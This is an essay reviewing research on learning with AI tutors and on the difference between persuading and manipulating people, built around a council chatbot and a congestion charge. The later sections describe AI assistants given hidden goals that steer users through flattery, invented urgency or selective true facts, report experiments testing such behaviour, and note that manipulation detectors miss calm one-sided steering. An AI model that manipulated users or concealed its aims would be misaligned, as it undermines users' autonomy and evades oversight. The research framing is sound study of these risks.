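Some participants thought they had learned a lot. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical of the AI and grew more confident in it. One of them complained in week 0 that the AI hadn't cited its sources, and said in week 4 that it had taught them to check a story against several sources. This looks like an illusion of understanding, because accuracy across the whole group was falling at the time. However, the classification seems rather loose, because the paper uses participant 48 as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

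The transcripts also suggest that guiding questions might help. When the chatbot asked them, participants were slightly less accurate about fakes during the conversation and somewhat more accurate afterwards, with a correlation of 0.29. The researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so they were likely to find a few correlations by chance, but this one fits the results for hints in the fractions experiment.

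### Ten years of mathematics homework

These experiments were short, and participants knew they were being studied. Rismanchian and colleagues instead used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require reading and moving a plot on the screen. If students had become faster or weaker at mathematics in general, their performance on both kinds of problem should have changed.

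In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to time spent on graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. No such fall appeared in supervised placement tests, where students couldn't easily use a chatbot.

To find out whether students had learned less, they examined 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had picked at random during supervised tests between 2020 and 2025. They modelled the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

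log(odds) = question effect + quarter effect + β × (quarters since ChatGPT's release, for word problems only)

The question effect accounts for some questions being harder than others, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changed all the scores at once. β is the extra change each quarter for word problems, which the researchers estimated at −0.026. Over eleven quarters, this multiplies the odds by e^(11 × −0.026), or about 0.75, a fall of 25%. In unsupervised tests β was +0.056, so the odds rose by 85%.

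Entrepreneur's *Is ChatGPT Dulling Your Brain?* mistakenly reported that students were "25% less likely" to answer word problems correctly. The 25% is a fall in the odds, and the fall in probability is smaller. For example, a student with a 60% chance of answering correctly has odds of 60/40, or 1.5. Reducing those odds by 25% gives 1.125, which is a 53% chance. Her chance has fallen by 7 percentage points, so she is about 12% less likely to be right. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval running from a 44% fall in the odds to a 2% fall.

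The contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests is the best evidence that AI was responsible. A change in the curriculum or a weaker year group wouldn't normally lower scores in one setting and raise them in the other. But the researchers never observed anyone using AI, and the homework records and test results came from different groups of students, so they couldn't link any student's copied homework to that student's wrong answers in the test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill. The comparison will become less useful as chatbots get better at reading graphs and operating a browser.

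### The MIT essay study

The study that received the most press coverage is much smaller. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 54 people to write essays while an electroencephalogram (EEG) recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), people who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. The researchers called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt". They also reported that ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 participants were left for that last session.

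*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) criticises the MIT study's small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistencies in reported results, and questions whether other researchers could reproduce the analyses. According to Refractor, the MIT researchers cautioned that their conclusions apply only to essay writing and that longer studies are needed. The Media Lab has stopped giving interviews about the study because it hasn't been peer reviewed.

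Even if the EEG results hold up, weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show that a person learned less from it, let alone that the tool damaged their brain. Editing a chatbot's draft is a different task from writing an essay, so we would expect different brain activity. The poor recall is more relevant to learning, though it's not very surprising that people remember less of a text they only partly wrote.

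*PAUSE* also cites a survey of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. This kind of survey can't show whether using AI weakens critical thinking or whether people who are weaker at it use AI more.

### Tutoring trials with better results

Other researchers have found that people learn well from AI that has been set up to teach. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in a well-designed class where students worked actively on problems and the other with an AI tutor made for the course. Every student tried both, in random order. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report in *One Click Away* that the AI tutor roughly doubled the learning gains on a test straight after the lesson. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* notes that the students also needed less time with the tutor. This is an impressive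 result against a strong alternative, but it covers only two lessons with a purpose-built tutor and doesn't show how much the students remembered a month later.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models that had only two short sets of instructions on how to teach. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question practice test for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, and then a second test with new questions. In the hour between the tests, each participant worked with an AI tutor, worked with a human tutor on a video call, or watched educational videos unrelated to the exam. Both kinds of tutor received the student's mistakes from the first test, and neither saw the second.

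Students with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers. Students with human tutors improved about as much as those with AI tutors. The estimated difference was 0.58 points in the human tutors' favour, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points in their favour to 1.03 in the AI's, and the researchers counted anything within about 4 points as equivalent. They couldn't establish equivalence on the verbal questions alone. The cheapest model cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor typically costs $75 an hour.

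This is good evidence that an hour with an AI can teach people something they can then use without it. It doesn't show that the AI was better than a textbook, because the comparison group wasn't studying for the exam. The second test came right after the session, and the researchers work for a company, Handshake AI.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from a model that Google had trained for teaching solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Oreopoulos and Low add that an expert human tutor checked the model's messages before the pupils saw them, so the trial tested an AI working with a tutor. The two organisations were also evaluating their own product.

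Oreopoulos and colleagues made a harder comparison by randomly assigning more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee to practise mathematics on the same platform with or without an AI tutor. The tutor avoided giving direct answers. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Pupils with the tutor took about 1.6 minutes longer per question, but after a mistake they were more likely to get the next attempt right.

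A week later the pupils took a short test in class. Among those who had to get three right answers in a row during practice, pupils with the AI scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised, a borderline statistically significant difference. On the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, the AI made essentially no difference. Philip Oreopoulos told FutureEd that the trial offered "some hints" of positive value, and that he didn't want to claim AI would be a game changer.

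He and Nina Low also ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy website, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils whose year groups used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial lessons gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more a year than pupils in the usual remedial lessons. A gain of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Oreopoulos and Low think that the same practice without the AI would have produced about the same gain.

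One likely reason is that the pupils hardly used the tutor. Almost all of them tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving pupils access to a tutor than about what they learn when they use one properly.

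Students who are lost may not know what to ask, because they "usually don't know what they don't know," as Angel Chung of the Wharton School told The Hechinger Report. Her team built a tutor that matches the difficulty of its practice problems to the student. Early results are encouraging, but they come from a draft paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. Entrepreneur also describes a study of more than 200 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in which students who used AI as a tutor got higher test scores and wrote better essays than those who had it draft their essays.

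The gains look smaller when researchers compare the AI with the same practice without it, or wait a week to test, except in the Harvard lessons, which did well against good teaching. The large trials also concern mathematics and exam questions, where a tutor can set a problem and mark the answer. A resident who chats about road pricing for an hour will probably read many explanations without having to solve anything. She could ask the model to invent some towns and have her predict what a charge would do in each, but most people don't think to do that.

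### If the model is always there

Someone might reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. The resident will have her phone tomorrow, so it may not matter what she can do without it. Few people mind being slower at long division than their grandparents were.

A philosophical version of this objection draws on *The Extended Mind*, a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind, and that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, just as other people believe things they aren't currently thinking about. The resident and her phone together can explain the charge and answer questions about towns with half-empty roads. If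 the phone is part of her mind, perhaps she does understand, and taking it away to test her is like taking away Otto's notebook and concluding that he doesn't know where the museum is.

For some skills, the objection is right. In the better of the two fractions experiments, the share of problems people solved without AI was 6 percentage points lower among those who had used it earlier. If an adult had no model available one time in twenty, that loss would lower her average by 0.3 points, and she would probably gain far more the other nineteen times. Liu and colleagues reply that fractions and reading are foundations for other skills, and that a child who hasn't mastered them can't go on to algebra or critical reasoning. This is a strong reason to worry about a ten-year-old, but a weaker one for a 50-year-old who uses her phone to split a restaurant bill.

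The comparison with Otto works less well for the congestion charge. Otto wrote the entries himself, and they stay the same until he changes them. A model composes a new answer each time, its developer can replace it overnight, and an operator can give it instructions that the resident never sees. If the council's assistant leaves out the shopkeepers' complaints, they will be missing from her "extended" understanding too, and she won't notice. Clark and Chalmers also count the notebook as part of Otto's mind partly because he accepts what it says automatically. The more automatically the resident accepts a model's answers, the stronger her claim that it is part of her mind, but the less likely she is to catch its mistakes.

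Rismanchian and colleagues draw a related distinction between cognitive offloading and what Shaw and Nave (2026) call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's output as her own answer with minimal scrutiny. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and whether the result makes sense, but a student who pastes the whole question into a chatbot may do neither.

So even someone who plans to have a model at hand all her life needs some ability of her own, if only to judge its answers. She may not need much, because checking an answer often takes less skill than producing it. If the model told the resident that the charge would cost her £6,900 a year instead of £690, she could see without redoing the multiplication that £5 a day for three days a week can't come to that much. But she has to know roughly what a sensible answer looks like, and for the charge this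 means being able to tell when a reason that holds on a crowded road stops holding on an empty one.

Students can be willing to challenge an AI. In the GRE trial, they disputed about 11% of the answers GPT-5.4 mini gave to its own quantitative practice problems. Northcutt and colleagues warn that these were disagreements, not confirmed errors, so some students may have been wrong. Willingness and a little knowledge may not be enough to catch wrong answers. Participants in the exam study by Palod and colleagues knew some physics, chemistry and mathematics, but still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

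None of this shows that relying on a model makes people worse at catching its mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct solutions, and Rani and colleagues removed the headlines that their chatbot had misjudged, so their participants had few if any mistakes to catch. A direct test would have one group practise with an accurate model and another practise alone, then give both a model that is sometimes wrong and count the errors each group finds.

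## Persuasion, manipulation and steering

A council's AI assistant might change a resident's mind about a congestion charge in a way she would resent if she knew how it had done it, even if she checked every claim it made and found no mistakes. Many people would call that manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the word covers, and most of their definitions assume a manipulator who wants something.

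Rational persuasion is easier to define. It changes someone's mind by giving them honest reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the persuader's goals should be open. A planner who wants the charge persuades the resident rationally if he shows her traffic counts from a city that has one, and they convince her after she has looked for flaws in them. Coercion leaves her no acceptable alternative, as when somebody threatens to have her sacked unless she votes yes. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between the two, but other kinds of influence fall there too, such as wearing a suit to a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulative.

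### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the victim isn't aware of how someone is influencing her and couldn't easily become aware of it. This definition fits an assistant with secret instructions very well. But Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) that people often manipulate each other openly. A teenager who nags his parents for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor what he wants. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that parents who notice the nagging can weigh it like any other consideration, so it is pressure rather than manipulation. That reply seems fair for nagging, but it is harder to accept when someone knowingly gives in to emotional blackmail.

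On a second account, manipulation bypasses reason. If cinemas could win votes by flashing "Vote yes" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, that would be a clear case. But such messages almost certainly don't work as well as people imagine, and ordinary manipulation rarely bypasses the victim's reasoning entirely. Even a guilt trip gives her something to think about. If every non-rational influence counted as manipulation, guilt trips would qualify, but so would graphic warnings about smoking and the question "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" Moti Gorin suggests a version in between, in which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The manipulator may let his victim reason as much as she likes, but what he tells her doesn't depend on what she has good reason to believe.

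Noggle's own account, first set out in 1996, starts from standards for states of mind. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. Noggle now argues that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement. He counts this as a mistake too, so he defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. He concedes that other philosophers may not accept this explanation of pressure.

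They also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a faulty state of mind. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer, and Noggle's early version judged faults by the influencer's own standards. Suppose a councillor wrongly but sincerely believes that traffic will bring the city to a halt within a year, and frightens the resident into supporting the charge. By his own standards he hasn't manipulated her, because he thinks her fear suits the facts. Jason Hanna and others apply an objective standard, by which her fear is misplaced. It is less clear how to apply the influencer's standards to a language model, which may not regard anything as a mistake.

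Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition will cover every case. He thinks acts are manipulative to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. Researchers who test AI models need something they can measure, so they use working definitions. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting her biases or misrepresenting information. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, look for hiddenness, exploiting a weakness, and tailoring the influence to the person, but they don't require all three.

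These definitions also differ on harm. Shen and colleagues separate the question of whether influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong, so under their definition an assistant could manipulate someone for her own good. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it changes no one's mind. They contrast this with the EU's AI Act, which prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

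### Four hard cases

Suppose the council's assistant has secret instructions to win support for the charge, but tells the resident only true things. It describes a city where queues shortened and bus use rose, and leaves out the shops that lost customers there. On the hidden-influence account, the assistant manipulates her. It probably does on Noggle's account too, because she is giving too much attention to one side, even though each of her new beliefs is true. The strict version of bypassing reason doesn't cover the case, since she may have reasoned carefully about everything she heard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that someone can manipulate people by selecting which accurate information to give them. Even nutrition labels may lead shoppers to choose food for health instead of taste.

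In another conversation, the assistant tells her that someone as thoughtful as she is will see the sense in the charge. She enjoys the compliment and agrees. If the charge is a good idea, her new belief is true, but she holds it for a bad reason. Massimo Renzo's account covers this, because he thinks a manipulator can succeed by getting someone to do what she has reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The hidden-influence account covers it only if she doesn't notice how the compliment is influencing her. The bad reason matters even when the conclusion is right, because the compliment would work just as well if the council tripled the charge.

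Flattery of this kind may be wrong even if it has good results. Noggle imagines a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. The man probably does the right thing overall, but it would be better to find an honest way to help her. The council's assistant has less excuse, because it can presumably explain why the charge is a good idea, if it is one.

Now suppose a drivers' association offers an assistant that says at the start of every conversation that it will argue against the charge, and then gives only that side. The assistant steers the resident, because the association chose the conclusion in advance and wouldn't change it in response to new evidence. But she knows what it is doing, so she can discount its arguments and ask someone else for the other side. If the arguments are honest, this doesn't seem to be manipulation, so steering is not always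 wrong.

Even after the announcement, the assistant would be manipulating people if it invented a deadline to rush them into voting. It is less clear whether it may use arguments that the association itself doesn't believe. The political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for persuasion in a democracy rule out such arguments, though barristers routinely use them.

In the fourth case, a developer trains a model on far more writing by transport planners than by shopkeepers, so the model presents road charges a little too favourably. Nobody intended this, and the operator has asked for balanced answers. The resident still ends up more confident in the charge than the evidence justifies, just as she did when the council gave the assistant secret instructions. Has anyone manipulated her?

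The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem, an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever wins the most votes for a candidate. We could say that manipulation requires no intention, or that it does and so the algorithm manipulates no one. Some philosophers prefer to say that technology manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without caring whether the method shows them any reasons for what the manipulator wants them to think. A developer who never checked its model for a political lean might be manipulative in this sense. A developer who checked as carefully as anyone could expect and still missed the lean would not be, even though the resident would be no better informed.

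The wider notion of steering does cover this case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Gorin's definition comes close, but he requires the failure to track reasons to be deliberate. Intentions still matter for blame, since the official who writes a secret instruction wrongs the residents in a way that the careful developer doesn't. But someone deciding whether to rely on the model's answers has to worry about the lean in both cases.

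### Whether true facts can wrong the listener

One could object that the council's assistant did nothing wrong when it told the resident only true things. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Manipulation wrongs a person by treating her as a thing to operate instead of someone to reason with.
2. To give her true facts and sound reasons is to reason with her.
3. She remains free to check them, doubt them and reject the conclusion.
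4. So influence that uses only true facts and sound reasons doesn't wrong her.

The first step comes from Kant's idea of respect for persons, and many philosophers accept something like it. The second step is weaker. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". The council's assistant picks each fact because it will win votes, and would have left that fact out if it had pointed the other way. The resident does the reasoning, but whoever chose the facts has largely determined her conclusion, since enough true evidence from one side can make a weak claim look strong. Renzo similarly argues that manipulators use their victims' ability to respond to reasons. If so, thinking carefully won't protect the resident much, and she may even be easier to persuade because she takes evidence seriously.

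Every adviser has to select, since nobody can tell the resident everything about road pricing, but a defender can't use that to excuse every omission. The assistant can still avoid leaving things out because mentioning them would lose the council votes. Noggle answers a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes in how people see their options. He points out that a passenger on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

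A better defence is that the resident can hear the other side elsewhere. This works in a courtroom, where both sides speak, and fairly well for the drivers' association, which has told her it is one-sided. It works badly for a private conversation with an assistant that seems neutral, because she has no particular reason to look for what it left out. She could ask it for the arguments against the charge, but the same instructions would shape that answer too.

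Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between two people, which helps to explain the difference. The resident expects one side from a campaigner and both sides from a public information service, so the same list of facts could wrong her if it comes from the council but not if it comes from the association. The argument from true facts therefore seems right about advocates who admit they are advocating but wrong about advisers who conceal it. Even an honest advocate may wrong her, without manipulating her, if it keeps producing excellent arguments after she asks it to drop the subject.

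### Testing a model with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal and measured how it affected people's views. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Depending on the study, participants considered a public policy, how to divide money between a safe and a risky fund, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

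Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. One group then read cards, while two others talked with the model for at least five exchanges. The researchers secretly instructed the model to argue for one side in both conversation groups, using manipulative tactics in one and without deceiving people or inventing anything in the other. Participants then rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a $3 bonus to support a campaign group. The researchers had made up the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and explained this afterwards.

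The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading and can't show how either would compare with balanced information. In the table, a "stronger view" means people moved further towards a side they already favoured, or moved towards a side after starting out neutral. "Changed sides" means they crossed the midpoint of the scale, and "agreed to act" means they signed the petition or asked to speak to an adviser.

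| Subject | Stronger view | Changed sides | Agreed to act | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both conversations beat the cards | Both beat the cards | Both beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Investment | Both beat the cards, and the manipulative one did best | Both beat the cards | No clear difference | Both beat the cards |
| Supplements | The non-manipulative one did worse than the cards | Only the manipulative one beat the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

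The results for supplements may reflect the study's design, because the cards on that subject took the form of reviews by ordinary users and seem to have been unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model duller and more repetitive on health, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious. Results differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country doesn't reliably predict results in another.

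The researchers then had a language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Each conversation contained several replies. If every reply had an independent 8.8% chance of including a tactic, about 37% of five-reply conversations would have included at least one.

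The more manipulative version used these tactics in more than three times as many replies, yet it was not clearly better at changing people's minds about policy. This suggests that the model didn't need many such tactics, though it doesn't prove that the two versions were equally effective. Shen and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier study by Sabour and others, in which a hidden incentive alone influenced people's financial and emotional decisions nearly as much as explicit psychological strategies did.

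Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned another group or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are shaky because the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons and had already revised them once after finding an error in how they filtered the data. The model may also have used fear and guilt when people were resisting it, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

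The eight tactics don't include the selective use of true facts, so a reply that gave three accurate points in favour of a policy and left out everything against it could count as free of manipulation. But on the hidden-influence account, the model was trying to manipulate people in every one of these conversations, because it always had a goal they didn't know about.

### Whether spotting tactics predicts belief change

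Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether signs of manipulation in a conversation indicate how much it changed someone's views. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing or whether schools should allow AI in the classroom. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that was bad for the user, such as making the user more dependent on it. In others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk.

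Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, and a smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash found almost the same figure. People whose assistant had a hidden harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

The researchers then scored every conversation with methods from earlier projects for detecting deception, manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no significant relationship with how far people's ratings changed (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The exception, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which would account for only about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues conclude that these detectors classify language and don't predict its effect on people.

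That conclusion is probably right, but the test was harsh. The researchers measured only the size of each change, so a participant who disliked the assistant's tactics and moved 20 points away from its aim counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. A detector could help predict which way people will move and still fail this test. GPT-4o also did the scoring, and another model might have judged the conversations differently. Participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether any of the changes lasted.

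Language models did better when researchers gave them a conversation and asked them to predict the person's final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models also had the person's first rating, which helps by itself because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to go down than up. It isn't clear how much the conversation improved their predictions.

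In a small check on the data, two trained people labelled the tactic in each of 98 turns and chose the same label only 55% of the time. They also rated 17 whole conversations, on a five-point scale, for how far the assistant was pursuing a hidden aim. They gave identical ratings to 13, and their agreement was still much better than for tactics after allowing for chance. With so few conversations this is only suggestive, but people may find it easier to recognise that an assistant is pushing a position than to say how. Unlike most residents asking about the charge, though, these two were looking for a hidden aim.

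Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also found that an argument's style was a poor guide to its effect. They had GPT-5 argue with people about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less belief change, while appeals to logic and emotion had no clear relationship with it. The main sample had only 32 people, but the same pattern appeared in 750 older debates.

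An official could check the council's assistant by searching its transcripts for threats, flattery and false deadlines. This would be worth doing because those tactics are objectionable whether or not they work. But the search would miss an assistant that calmly listed only the true points in favour of the charge, or one with a bias that nobody intended. The official would catch these only by finding out what the assistant would have told residents if the evidence had gone against the charge.

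## How to tell learning from steering

An hour with an assistant has changed the resident's mind about the congestion charge, and she wonders whether she has learned something or whether somebody has steered her. She could search the conversation for flattery and false deadlines, but an assistant can steer her with calm, true statements. She would do better to ask five questions about her new view:

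1. Would she have moved the other way if the facts had been different?
2. Would an adviser with other interests have led her to the same view?
3. Can she defend the view and apply it to new cases without help?
4. Would she still hold it after learning how the adviser chose its reasons?
5. Does it weaken when she meets good evidence against it?

Each of these tests gets some cases wrong, so a view that passes one may still fail another.

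### If the facts had been different

An adviser's influence is truth-sensitive to the degree that the adviser would have influenced the listener differently if the facts had been different. A thermometer is useful for a similar reason, since its reading would change if the room got colder.

Suppose ten equally strong and independent considerations bear on whether the charge is a good idea, seven for it and three against. Each one in favour doubles the odds and each one against halves them. The resident starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. If an assistant gives her all ten, her odds become

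2⁷ × (1/2)³ = 2⁴ = 16 to 1,

which is 94%. If the drivers' association's assistant gives her only the three against, they become (1/2)³, or 1 to 8, which is 11%. Everything she hears is true in both conversations, and she draws the right conclusion from what she hears.

Suppose instead that the evidence had contained three considerations for the charge and seven against it. The table shows what she would conclude in each case.

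| What the assistant gives her | Seven for, three against | Three for, seven against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten considerations | 94% | 6% | 88 points |
| Every consideration in favour | 99% | 89% | 10 points |
| Every consideration against | 11% | 1% | 10 points |
| Any three considerations against | 11% | 11% | None |

An assistant that always picks three points against the charge leaves her at 11% whatever the evidence is, so its influence isn't truth-sensitive at all. Given the actual facts, it would give her the same three points as an assistant that lists every consideration against the charge, so nobody could tell from her transcript which one she had used.

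The essay *The Bottom Line* compares two people judging which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so different signs would have led to a different conclusion. A hired arguer writes the conclusion first and then looks for signs to support it, so his conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid him more. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) uses the word "rhetoric" for changing people's views to serve a practical aim, without caring whether this helps them find the truth.

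An official with access to the council's assistant could run this test by giving it one set of documents in which a trial charge shortened the queues and another in which it didn't, then comparing what it told residents. The resident can only ask the assistant what it would recommend if the trial had failed, and an assistant with secret instructions might claim that it would change its advice even if it wouldn't.

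But suppose an assistant studies the evidence honestly, concludes that the charge is a good idea, and then flatters the resident into agreeing. If the evidence had pointed the other way, it would have flattered her into opposing the charge. Her belief follows the evidence, but she holds it because she was flattered. The test can also wrongly reject good teaching. A teacher whose syllabus requires her to say that smoking causes lung cancer would say so even if a new study cast doubt on it, but her pupils still learn something true and well supported. In that case, we would have to ask how the people who wrote the syllabus reached their view.

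### Asking an adviser with other interests

The resident could put the same question to the council's assistant and the drivers' association's assistant. If the council's assistant listed all seven points in favour, she would reach 99% on those alone, and she would reach 11% on the association's three points alone. If she heard both, she would have all ten points and reach 94%, so two one-sided advisers can inform her as well as one honest one.

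This works only if both of them tell her everything on their side. If the council's assistant stops after its three favourite points, she will have heard three points for and three against, and will be back at 50%. She may think she has had a balanced discussion.

Agreement is more useful when it goes against an adviser's interests. If even the drivers' association's assistant concedes that the charge would shorten the queues, she has a good reason to believe it. If the two assistants disagree, she can't tell which is steering her, because even an honest adviser will disagree with one determined to reach the opposite conclusion. Two companies' models can also agree merely because they were trained on the same slanted writing.

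### Defending the view alone

If the resident closes the chat and tries to explain the charge to a neighbour, she will find out whether she can do more than repeat that it cuts congestion. The experiments on learning with AI suggest that she would often be surprised by how little she could explain. Rani and colleagues, discussing earlier debunking research, say it is unclear how much conversations with a chatbot change people's beliefs by teaching them to judge claims for themselves, and how much people are relying on it.

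This test wrongly passes a resident who has heard all seven points in favour and none against. She can explain each point, apply it to electric cars and answer most of her neighbour's questions, but she is 99% confident when she should be 94% confident. If the assistant had picked its points from a much weaker case, she might be just as fluent and much further from the truth. The neighbour could make the test harder by asking her for the best argument against the charge. The test also fails many good beliefs, such as a belief about what time the first bus leaves.

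### Learning how the adviser chose its reasons

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer" whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law allows him to make only true statements, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If there are enough such signs to choose from, it seems he could make a buyer believe anything. A reader objected in the comments that the buyer shouldn't start from the same probabilities if she knows a clever arguer is choosing what she hears.

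The resident can make a similar allowance for the association's three points, which took her to 11%. Suppose she learns that there are ten equally strong considerations, and that the assistant gave her every one that counts against the charge. She can then infer that the other seven favour it, even though she has no idea what they are. Her odds become

1/8 × 2⁷ = 16 to 1,

and she is at 94% again, exactly where she would have been if the assistant had told her everything. Three arguments against the charge have ended up making her much more confident in it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* describes this effect in general terms. If an opponent who wanted to change your mind had nothing better to offer, his arguments can be a reason to move away from his conclusion.

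She can recover the full 94% only because she knows how many considerations there are and that the assistant gave her every one that counts against the charge. If the assistant would have stopped at three points however many it had, she would learn only that at least three of the ten count against the charge, which is likely either way.

To work out how much this should move her, suppose each consideration doubles or halves the odds, so we can treat it as pointing the right way two times in three. At least three of the ten would then count against the charge about 70% of the time if it was a good idea, and 99.7% of the time if it was a bad one. This multiplies her odds by 0.70/0.997, or about 0.7, and takes her from 50% to 41%. Her original 11% was much too low, but she has no basis for 94% either. She will rarely know how many considerations there are, so learning that she was shown a selection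 should usually move her most of the way back to her starting estimate and give her a reason to look for the ones left out.

Real people do seem to discount advice when they learn how it was chosen. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and 6.3 among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions.

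The label probably made no difference because 98–99% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI. Showing people the instructions halved the effect. It isn't clear whether half was the right amount, because that depends on what the chatbot left out about each policy. Participants also saw the instructions before the conversation, when they could still argue back, and they reported arguing back more. Someone who learns of the instructions a week later might discount the chatbot's reasons less, or may have forgotten which reasons came from it.

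A second experiment found no clear effect of this kind. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model that gave them evidence against it. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people who knew the AI would try to change their minds, and by 10.9 among people who didn't. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

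The two results may not conflict. The evidence against most popular conspiracy theories is strong, so it should still convince people who know that someone is using it to persuade them. A one-sided case for a policy leaves out much more than a case against a conspiracy theory does. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also showed people that the chatbot had been told to conceal its aim, which could have put them off regardless of the topic.

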